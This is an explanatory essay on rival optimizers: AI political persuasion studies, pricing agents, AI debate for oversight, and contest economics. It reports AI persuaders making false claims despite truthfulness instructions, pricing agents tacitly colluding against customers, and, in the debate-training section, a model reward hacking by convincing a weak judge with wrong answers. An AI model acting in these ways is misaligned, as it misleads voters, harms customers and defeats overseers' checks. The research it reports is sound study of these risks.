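Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants gave their views on one of ten British policy questions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and gave their views again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the issues and researched them in advance.

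| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same group of debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader in the main studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

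The advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They also tested whether people would give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by about 21p, compared with less than 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

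When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### More claims, but not more accurate ones

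In Hackenburg and colleagues' main studies, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. This suggests that an inaccurate claim helped about as much as an accurate one.

In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert notes that in the two large studies from 2025, inaccurate information tended to increase as persuasive power increased, but that neither study claims false information is more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may get more of them wrong. If so, a campaign could insist on accuracy without losing votes, as long as its chatbot still had enough true claims to use, though checking each claim would probably leave it with fewer.

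In the political experiments, models made false claims even when instructed to be truthful. This differs from the sales pitches and courtroom speeches in the previous section, where training rewarded models for winning and they learned to invent details. Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Two campaigns could therefore use the same model with the same instructions and still expose voters to different amounts of false information.

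Voters are poorly placed to notice inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

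### Warnings and accusations of bias

People are less easily persuaded when they expect someone to try. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom saw a short warning that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their views by about half. Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference.

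If everyone sees such a warning, it weakens both campaigns' chatbots. The balance between them could stay the same, while each voter's opinions move less. A campaign might prefer to discredit only the other side's chatbot.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make it less persuasive. Participants talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct economic misconceptions such as the belief that a trade deficit makes a country poorer. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. Without a message about bias, 34% of participants reversed their view completely,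 compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest message, who also wrote more and argued back more.

Here the accusation helped people keep beliefs that most economists reject. A campaign can therefore weaken a rival's persuasion without making an argument of its own, even when the rival's information is accurate.

### How often does anyone talk politics with a chatbot?

Nearly all these experiments paid people to discuss a political topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups.

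For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues then treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but about a tenth the size of the open one.

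One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Yet people who did receive the arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. A typical covert conversation had 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open one.

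Timing may also have mattered. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert argument could be weeks old. The covert argument's effect was larger among participants who had an opening for it in the previous day, though Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't a clean experiment.

Even though the chatbot was restrained, participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch and might lose customers.

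Few people talk to chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. If a campaign could persuade 1% of voters to have a conversation that shifted their votes by 21 points, the whole electorate would move by 0.21 points. That is in the same range as the small effects of ordinary campaign contact, though it could still decide a very close election.

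### Would AI on both sides cancel out?

Suppose two campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, and each chatbot talks to a random 10% of voters. About 1% of voters hear from both, and 18% hear from only one. The national result stays the same because as many voters move one way as the other, but most of the people who change their minds never hear the opposing case.

Campaigns also choose which voters to target. In 2008, Obama's campaign focused more on the most competitive states than McCain's did. Two campaigns could therefore spend the same amount overall and still leave one side ahead in the places that decide the election.

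The problem may be greater if the persuasion comes from the companies that run chatbots. Someone who mainly uses one company's chatbot would mainly hear that company's slant. Two companies pushing in opposite directions could leave the national vote unchanged while moving their users further apart. Researchers did not observe this in these studies, and the result from Velez and colleagues suggests that covert persuasion would be weak.

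#### Unequal money and unequal access

Campaigns also differ in what they can spend and which tools they choose. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November 2026 that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's US midterm elections. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, so the two sides' use of AI was not symmetric.

The figures don't show that voters saw nine Republican ads for every Democratic one, because Democrats could answer with ads made in the usual way. They also give each side's share of the ads, not its share of the money. And an AI-generated video is still an advertisement. The experiments with chatbots say little about whether it persuades better than one made by people. (A later section covers promises by parties to limit such material.)

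Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides depend on the same few AI systems, even with equal access, the companies that control those systems gain influence because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the models always argued the position they were given, but the experiment tested only one side of each of two issues. Cheap AI could also help small campaigns and charities by giving them skilled advocacy they could not otherwise afford.

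#### The missing experiment

All these experiments used one persuader per conversation. No known experiment has exposed the same people to two AI persuaders arguing opposite sides of a political question. El and Zou had voters compare competing campaign statements, but a language model played the voters.

A direct test would need four groups: one that talks to neither chatbot, one that talks only to A's, one that talks only to B's, and one that talks to both. If A's chatbot alone moves people 13 points one way and B's alone moves them 13 points the other, the group that talks to both should end up where it started, provided the effects simply subtract. They may not, because people might be influenced more by the chatbot they talk to last, or remember only the arguments for the side they already preferred. They might also stop responding to either side, as with late canvassing.

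Participants' views could change even if the average didn't. If half of them start at 40 on a 100-point scale and half at 60, the average is 50. It would still be 50 if hearing both chatbots moved everyone to 50, or if it moved the two halves apart to 30 and 70.

### What stays with the public

If opposing arguments do subtract, the number of claims behaves much like effort in a Tullock contest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. With *x*₁ claims from A and *x*₂ from B, that gives

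net shift towards A = *k* (log *x*₁ − log *x*₂) = *k* log(*x*₁/*x*₂)

where *k* measures how strongly people respond. Tripling both sides' claims therefore leaves the voter's opinion where it was, but not the number of false claims. The table uses the 12 and 37 claims from the slow and fast AI, and the difference of about 4 points between them. It assumes that one claim in five is false, which is an invented figure.

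| | Both make 12 claims | A makes 37, B makes 12 | Both make 37 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net shift towards A | 0 | about 4 points | 0 |
| Claims the voter hears | 24 | 49 | 74 |
| False claims the voter hears | about 5 | about 10 | about 15 |

When both sides speed up, the voter hears three times as many false claims, but also about 59 true ones instead of about 19, so the voter could be better informed overall. B's chatbot might correct some of A's errors, which would reduce the harm, or it might ignore them and add its own. Nobody knows which is more common in political conversations, because no persuader in these experiments had a rival to correct it.

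Researchers have found that models make inaccurate claims and that people struggle to recognize them. In their long follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, but not whether people still believed a particular false claim. It is plausible that models leave people with lasting false beliefs, but these experiments didn't establish it.

The measured effects on trust are small and mostly concern chatbots. Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about political bias reduced it by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion left trust in the service about the same, though users found the service more biased. These studies didn't test the more serious fear that people who meet persuasive AI everywhere will stop trusting elections or one another.

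Evidence on polarization is thin and mixed. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot before discussing an issue with other people. Those whose chatbot opposed their view trusted it less but changed their opinions more. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found that moderates seemed easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed. If that holds more widely, two opposing chatbots could pull moderates in both directions and further entrench people with more extreme views. But that result was exploratory, and no chatbot faced a rival one.

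The AI experiments measured opinions, preferences and small donations, not whether people went on to vote. The television study suggests that total turnout might hardly change if each side's AI encouraged its own supporters to vote and discouraged the other side's. Researchers would need voting records for each party's supporters to notice the effect.

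## When opposing optimizers leave the public better off

Price competition can benefit other people even when the rivals' efforts cancel out, whereas most of the contests described so far harmed them. When two rivals cut their prices by the same amount, neither takes customers from the other, but every customer pays less.

### Two sellers cutting prices

Suppose A and B sell the same product, which costs each of them 4 to make. Customers buy from whichever seller is cheaper and split evenly if the prices are equal. At a price of 10, 100 people buy. At 8, another 20 people buy, and they value the product at 9 on average. The table shows each seller's profit.

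| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | A gets 300, B gets 300 | A gets 0, B gets 480 |
| **A charges 8** | A gets 480, B gets 0 | A gets 240, B gets 240 |

Each seller makes more by charging 8 whatever the other charges, so both charge 8 and each makes 240 instead of 300. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The price cuts look wasted if we count only the sellers, because each still has half the market and makes 60 less.

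But the original 100 customers save 2 each, and the 20 new ones pay 8 for something they value at 9. Customers gain 220 and sellers lose 120, for a net gain of 100. This net gain comes from the 20 extra sales, since each item costs 4 to supply and is worth 9 to the customer. The other 120 that customers gain is a transfer from sellers.

The rivals' relative position depends on the difference between their efforts, and the effect on everyone else depends on the sum, as with A and B's flood of messages. Here, though, that effect is a saving. If the sellers agreed to hold back, which would be price-fixing, they would gain 120 and their customers would lose 220.

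The price cuts don't have to stop at 8, because either seller could take the whole market again by charging 7. In the standard theory, named after Joseph Bertrand, sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price is close to cost. If the goods differ a little, the price settles somewhat higher because fewer customers switch to save a small amount.

Price competition can still hurt outsiders when a seller lowers its costs at someone else's expense, as with the cheap pesticide in the first section.

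### Pricing agents that avoid a price war

Customers get these savings only if the sellers compete. An AI agent that sets prices day after day may find that a cut today leads its rival to cut tomorrow. Suppose A and B both charge 10 until one of them cuts, after which both charge 8 for good. The first to cut gains 180 once and then loses 60 in every later period. As in Hu's model of sellers manipulating an AI's recommendations, they hold back only if *δ*, the weight they put on next period's profit, is high enough:

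60*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 180, and so *δ* ≥ 0.75

In Hu's model, restraint protected the AI's users, but here it costs customers money. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high without discussing it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. Agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing products over many rounds. They could see their own sales and profits but not how demand worked. The researchers made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximize profit.

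| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
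| Five patient agents | 3% |

In their written reasons, the patient agents often mentioned avoiding a price war. Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

More sellers should make collusion harder. If five sellers shared the market in the example above, each would make 120 by holding at 10, and the first to cut would make 480. Holding at 10 would require a *δ* of about 0.94. The results for four and five agents fit this, but three agents charged more than two did, which the simple theory doesn't predict.

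How a firm sets up its agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired each of seven standard learning algorithms with itself and with each of the others. Prices ended near cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that left out an algorithm called UCB, although this could take millions of rounds. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum, so prices can stay high even without a language model.

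Language-model agents kept prices high when they read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, but moved towards the competitive price when they read a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what determined the price.

#### One person who sets prices by hand

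Some sellers will not use an AI agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models *N* sellers with no costs and a maximum price of 1, where the seller with the lowest price makes the sale. AI agents keep the price high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand, using a simple strategy that over time earns about as much as the best fixed price would have.

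If that seller had been making no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

(ln *N* + 1)/*N*

This is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100. It falls because the threatened punishment has to be severe enough to deter price cuts. Ten sellers who split the market at a price of 1 make 0.1 each. If the others responded to a cut by charging 0.5, a seller could make nearly 0.5 by charging slightly less, so the price would not have held at 1. The punishment price has to be much lower, and the person pricing by hand triggers it.

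The result fails if the agents can adapt to which sellers have stopped using AI. In that case, the price can stay high no matter how many sellers there are.

Evidence from real markets agrees with the experiments. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them. They also see support for the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because it targeted data sharing between competitors. But their own experiment took data away from only one of two sellers, while a ban on sharing would affect both. In Bichler and colleagues' study, the agents that relied on summaries of their own profits did compete, and their situation is closer to what a ban would create.

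### When opposed persuaders reveal the truth

Competition to persuade can lead the public to better decisions, much as competition between sellers can lead to lower prices. Lawyers and journalists often assume that the truth comes out if both sides argue their case. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this is true, using a model in which the parties can leave evidence out but can't fake it.

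Suppose A sells a car with a safety score of 6 out of 10, and B sells a rival car. Both sellers have the test results for A's car. If a buyer thinks the car deserves 8, B gains by publishing the results. If the buyer thinks it deserves 4, A gains by publishing them. One of the sellers has a reason to correct any belief other than 6, so the buyer doesn't have to know which tests exist or be suspicious of anyone.

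A sceptical and well-informed buyer might not need B. If A's car had scored 10, A would have published the result, so the buyer can infer from A's silence that it scored 9 or less. A seller whose car scored 9 would then publish too, to keep buyers from assuming a lower score, and so on down the scale. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary for such a buyer and is generally not enough for a naive one. But sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a buyer's lack of knowledge and scepticism.

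But rivals for the same customers sometimes want to hide the same fact. If both cars have the same dangerous fault, neither seller wants to mention it.

Even persuaders with completely opposed interests may not reveal everything. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that there is always an equilibrium in which they do, because once one side has revealed everything, the other can't change anything by hiding its evidence. But there may also be equilibria that reveal less. Ruling these out requires a further condition, which in ordinary decisions can hold only if each possible state of the world calls for a different action. A voter's choice between two candidates doesn't meet this condition.

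Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, modeled persuaders who choose what information to produce and found that the effect of competition is "ambiguous in general". They identified the condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each must be able to add any available information, whatever the others have revealed. If only A can test its own cars, B can't supply the information A leaves out.

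Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence is costly, each party may leave it to the others, and the person deciding can be worse off with more parties. When hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, more disclosure by one side encourages more by the other. AI makes evidence easier both to find and to fake, so this theory alone doesn't settle whether AI persuaders would inform people better.

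In a laboratory experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), a second persuader increased the total information revealed and the decision maker's earnings. But the two persuaders didn't reveal everything, as the theory had predicted.

### AI systems arguing before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using this kind of opposition to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In AI debate, two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge can question it.

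*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three short turns each. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the debates, and about half began with the wrong general belief about the subject.

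Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains are real but modest. Guessing between two statements would give 50%, so about half of the rise to 57.6% could have come from judges who merely lost confidence in a wrong answer and picked again at random. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

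AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Mixing different models reversed this pattern.

#### What makes debate work

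*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score averaged its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

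In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had a critic, summarizing the criticism instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that hearing both sides helps little if the judge stops checking.

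The debaters also need access to the same evidence. In several earlier experiments, two debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and each could quote what the other left out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judged a single consultant, many of their mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate has helped less consistently when nothing was hidden from the judge.

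Training debaters to win brings back the danger that El and Zou found in sales pitches. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdict of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training went on. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

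This worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut explanations that might have helped. Rivals in an open market would also have to accept a limit on excess effort or have one imposed on them.

Having two models oppose each other may not be the best way to use them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when two models worked together to resolve a disagreement than when the models debated it. Part of debate's benefit may therefore come from having a second opinion.

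### Advisers whose biases offset each other

Debate relies on someone to set the rules. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines whether a market of biased AI advisers could serve a user well without anyone in that role.

In one hypothetical example, a doctor choosing between two drugs consults two AI advisers, each backed by the maker of one drug. Each adviser's objective is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 2 if the doctor prescribes its backer's drug. The doctor always prescribes one drug or the other, so exactly one adviser gets the bonus, and the average of their objectives is the patient's benefit plus 1. That 1 is the same whichever drug the doctor picks, so the average objective favors the drug that is better for the patient, just as the doctor does.

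The general condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' interests comes within *ε* of the user's in every situation, apart from a constant like that 1. This means the user's interests lie in or near the convex hull of the advisers' interests.

In one version of the model, the doctor tests all the advisers and then relies on the best one. The argument for why this works goes as follows:

1. Suppose the advisers have reached an equilibrium in which the doctor gets worse results than a perfectly aligned adviser would give.
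2. Any adviser could switch to giving that ideal advice, and the doctor would then choose it.
3. Since none of them switches, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one.
4. Their weighted average must then like it at least as much too. But that average matches the doctor's interests, and the doctor prefers the ideal advice, which is a contradiction.

If the match is only approximate, the doctor does at most 2*ε* worse than with an aligned adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 0.05 means a loss of no more than 0.1.

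This condition is easy to break. If the best treatment is sometimes no drug at all, both advisers are biased against it, so their biases no longer offset and no weighting of their advice removes the problem. Adding a third drug company wouldn't help, but adding an insurer that wants to avoid paying for drugs might.

Collina, Goel and colleagues made 100 AI advisers by varying a prompt, to see how often a suitable mix exists. The best mix's error was about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ethical judgments and 71–75% lower on film ratings. A simple average did poorly, and was worse than the best single adviser on film ratings. These tests show that a good mix can exist, but they don't show that competition would lead advisers to it. In small simulated markets, users did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and a second adviser usually helped a lot.

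The theory also assumes that users can work out which adviser serves them best. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, so real users might reward the wrong adviser.

#### Competition that leaves users worse off

In other models, AI providers care about how many users they attract, and more competition can then hurt users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) considers two platforms that each choose one AI model to offer. Half the users get 0.90 from model 1 and 0.85 from model 2. The other half get 0.35 from model 1 and 0.80 from model 2. The platforms pick different models, each user goes to the better one, and the average user gets 0.85. Adding a third model to the pool lowers the average to 0.84.

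A third model worth 0.91 to the first group and 0.77 to the second (both invented values) would do this. A platform that adopts it wins the whole first group. The other platform earns 0.40 by keeping the second group with model 2, but 0.42 by switching to the new model and splitting both groups. So both platforms offer the new model. The first group gains 0.01 and the second loses 0.03.

*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) considers two platforms that learn from their users' data. The platform with more users can give better recommendations even if its algorithm is worse, so users may stay with it because everyone else does. Requiring the platforms to share data doesn't fully solve this problem, since each user would rather let others try the uncertain options and then benefit from what they learn.

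These results are compatible with the one about biased advisers because they concern platforms that care only about how many users they have, whereas the advisers' owners care what the user finally does. Having many providers therefore doesn't guarantee that users benefit. They benefit when the providers' biases offset each other and users can recognize better service and switch to it.

### Would outsiders pay to stop it?

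People outside these contests would pay to keep them going, whereas they would pay to stop the wasteful ones. The comparison has to be with both sides stopping, because if only one stops, the other wins.

Customers would pay up to 220 to keep A and B cutting prices. Now suppose 100 buyers each spend time worth 1 reading two opposing arguments, and the right choice is worth 20 more to a buyer than the wrong one. If the arguments are checkable and lead ten more buyers to choose correctly, the buyers gain 200 and spend time worth 100. If fewer than five more chose correctly, the buyers would pay to stop the same arguments. In the first section's example, the public lost time worth 2 to the messages and the platform made a profit of 1.

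| Contest | Outsiders | Rivals | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cuts | +220 | −120 | +100 |
| Arguments that lead ten more buyers to choose correctly | +100 | −60 | +40 |
| Arguments that change no one's choice for the better | −100 | −60 | −160 |
| Attention-seeking messages | −1 | −4 | −5 |

(The rivals' cost of 60 for making their arguments is invented too.) The last column matters because outsiders might want a contest to continue even when it costs the rivals more than the outsiders gain. It also helps to ask each group of outsiders separately, since the public would pay to end the messages while the platform would pay to keep them. Investors' and exchanges' answers about fast trading may also differ.

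People can answer well only if they know how the contest affects them. Those who can't tell false claims from true ones might pay to continue a contest that misleads them. A better test is what they would pay if they knew which claims were false. They would still pay to continue informative advertising, but not a stream of persuasive fabrications.

Rivals often do several of these things at once. For example, A and B may cut prices, publish honest comparisons and flood customers with messages. Customers would welcome an agreement to send fewer messages, but not one that also stopped the price cuts. The sellers would profit from either agreement.

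## How rivals can agree to hold back

An agreement to send fewer messages would help both A and B, but each would gain by breaking it while the other kept to it. Coordinated restraint, in which all rivals reduce their effort, lasts only if a rival would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. Rivals who will meet again can threaten to raise their effort again if the other side breaks it.

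### Rivals who keep meeting

Suppose two equal rivals play a Tullock contest for a prize of *V* in every period. If neither makes any effort, each expects *V*/2. If they fight, each expects *V*/2 − *rV*/4. They agree to make no effort, and to fight forever if either breaks the agreement.

A cheat needs almost no effort to win, because its rival makes none. It takes *V* instead of *V*/2, so it gains *V*/2 once, and in every later period it loses *rV*/4. With *δ* again as the weight on next period's profit, the later losses are worth *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times *rV*/4 today, so restraint holds if

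*δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *rV*/4 ≥ *V*/2, and so *δ* ≥ 2/(2 + *r*)

For rivals to hold back, *δ* must be at least two thirds when *r* = 1, but only one half when *r* = 2, where a fight uses up the whole prize. So the most wasteful contests are also the easiest to stop, provided the rivals expect to meet again.

With *n* rivals at *r* = 1, a rival that cheats gains *V* − *V*/*n* once and then loses *V*/*n* − *V*/*n*² in each later period. The condition becomes *δ* ≥ *n*/(*n* + 1), so the threshold is 0.83 for five rivals and 0.91 for ten.

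Cheating is also more tempting if it takes time to discover. If the other side notices only after *T* periods, the cheat collects the extra *V*/2 in each of them, and *δ*ᵀ, rather than *δ*, has to meet the same bound. At *r* = 1, a delay of four periods raises the lowest workable *δ* from 0.67 to 0.90, and a delay of 12 raises it to 0.97. Cheating through personalized messages is hard to detect because a firm can't see what its rival sends to other people.

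Everyone must also expect the contest to continue. In a final period that both sides can see coming, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both fight. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the period before, or in any earlier one, so the agreement fails. Pigou described a similar problem in farming, where tenants nearing the end of a lease often took so much out of the land that yields stayed low for years. A tenant who needed a good reputation to rent the next farm had some reason to take more care. By the same reasoning, a political party that will fight many elections has more reason to keep a promise than a candidate who will never run again.

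These conditions don't depend on *h*, the harm to third parties, so rivals hold back just as readily whether each message costs the public a penny or a pound. Sellers can keep prices high by holding back in the same way. The public therefore can't count on restraint where it would do the most good.

#### Agreeing to do less

Rivals who are too impatient for a complete truce may still manage a partial one. With a prize of 100, *r* = 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, rivals who fight each make an effort of 25 and expect a profit of 25. If they agree to limit their effort to 4 each, each expects a profit of 46. A cheat does best by raising its effort to 16, which gives it an 80% chance of winning and an expected profit of 64. It gains 18 once but loses 21 in every later period, so the limit holds if *δ* is at least 0.46.

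The same calculation shows that rivals with a *δ* of 0.5 can't stop altogether, but they can each limit their effort to about 2.8, a ninth of what it would be in a fight. A limit works better than a ban because a rival that cheats needs more effort to win when the other side is also making some.

Such limits are harder to maintain when effort costs less. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1, a limit of 4 holds only if *δ* is at least 0.61, and the lowest limit that rivals with a *δ* of 0.5 can maintain rises to 28. A truce that worked when people wrote the messages could therefore collapse when software writes them, even if both sides are as patient as before.

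### When everyone sees the problem and nothing changes

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) study a case where they think repeated meetings won't help rivals hold back. Firms replace workers with AI, the laid-off workers spend less, and every firm in the market loses sales.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automating a job saves a firm $30, but the lost wages reduce spending at five equal firms by a total of $50. The firm that automates loses only $10 of that spending, so it gains $20 overall. If all five firms automate one job each, each saves $30 but loses $50, so each ends up $20 worse off. The workers lose too, so nobody benefits.

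Every firm in this model knows what is happening, but talking about it makes no difference, because each firm profits more by automating whatever the others do. Talking is enough when people only need to make the same choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, but here each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give reasons why a threat of retaliation would not work either. Firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does. Automation is expensive to reverse, so punishing a firm doesn't undo what it has done. And cheating is harder to detect when there are many firms. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers' formal model has only one round, so they have not proved that retaliation would fail if firms interacted repeatedly.

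More productive AI makes the problem worse. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm also expects to take customers from its rivals by automating. When all of them automate equally, these gains cancel, and the firms end up with more automation than they would have chosen together. Customers do get more for their money, but the model's measure of surplus leaves this out.

The result depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the near term, because workers in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting falls in income.

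They then compare policies. A tax on profits doesn't change a firm's decision to automate, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A universal basic income supports demand but doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more job. In the example, a tax of 40 on each automated job, equal to the loss to the other four firms, does work. By automating a job, the firm would save 30 but lose 10 in sales and pay 40 in tax, so it keeps the worker.

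### Taxing effort

A tax can restrain a contest in the same way. If the government charges *t* for each unit of effort, the price of a unit rises from *c* to *c* + *t*, and each side's effort in a symmetric Tullock contest becomes

*x* = *rV* / (4(*c* + *t*))

Holding effort at some level *x* requires a tax *t* of *rV*/(4*x*) − *c*, so whenever AI lowers *c*, *t* has to rise by the same amount. The table uses a prize of 100, *r* = 1 and harm of 0.5 per unit.

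| | *c* = 1, no tax | *c* = 0.1, no tax | *c* = 0.1, tax of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per side | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Each side pays, including tax | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Resources both sides use up | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Harm to third parties | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Cost to society | 75 | 300 | 30 |

The tax returns effort to its pre-AI level, and society ends up better off than it was before AI because most of what the rivals pay is now a transfer to the government. A percentage tax on spending would have to reach 900% to do the same.

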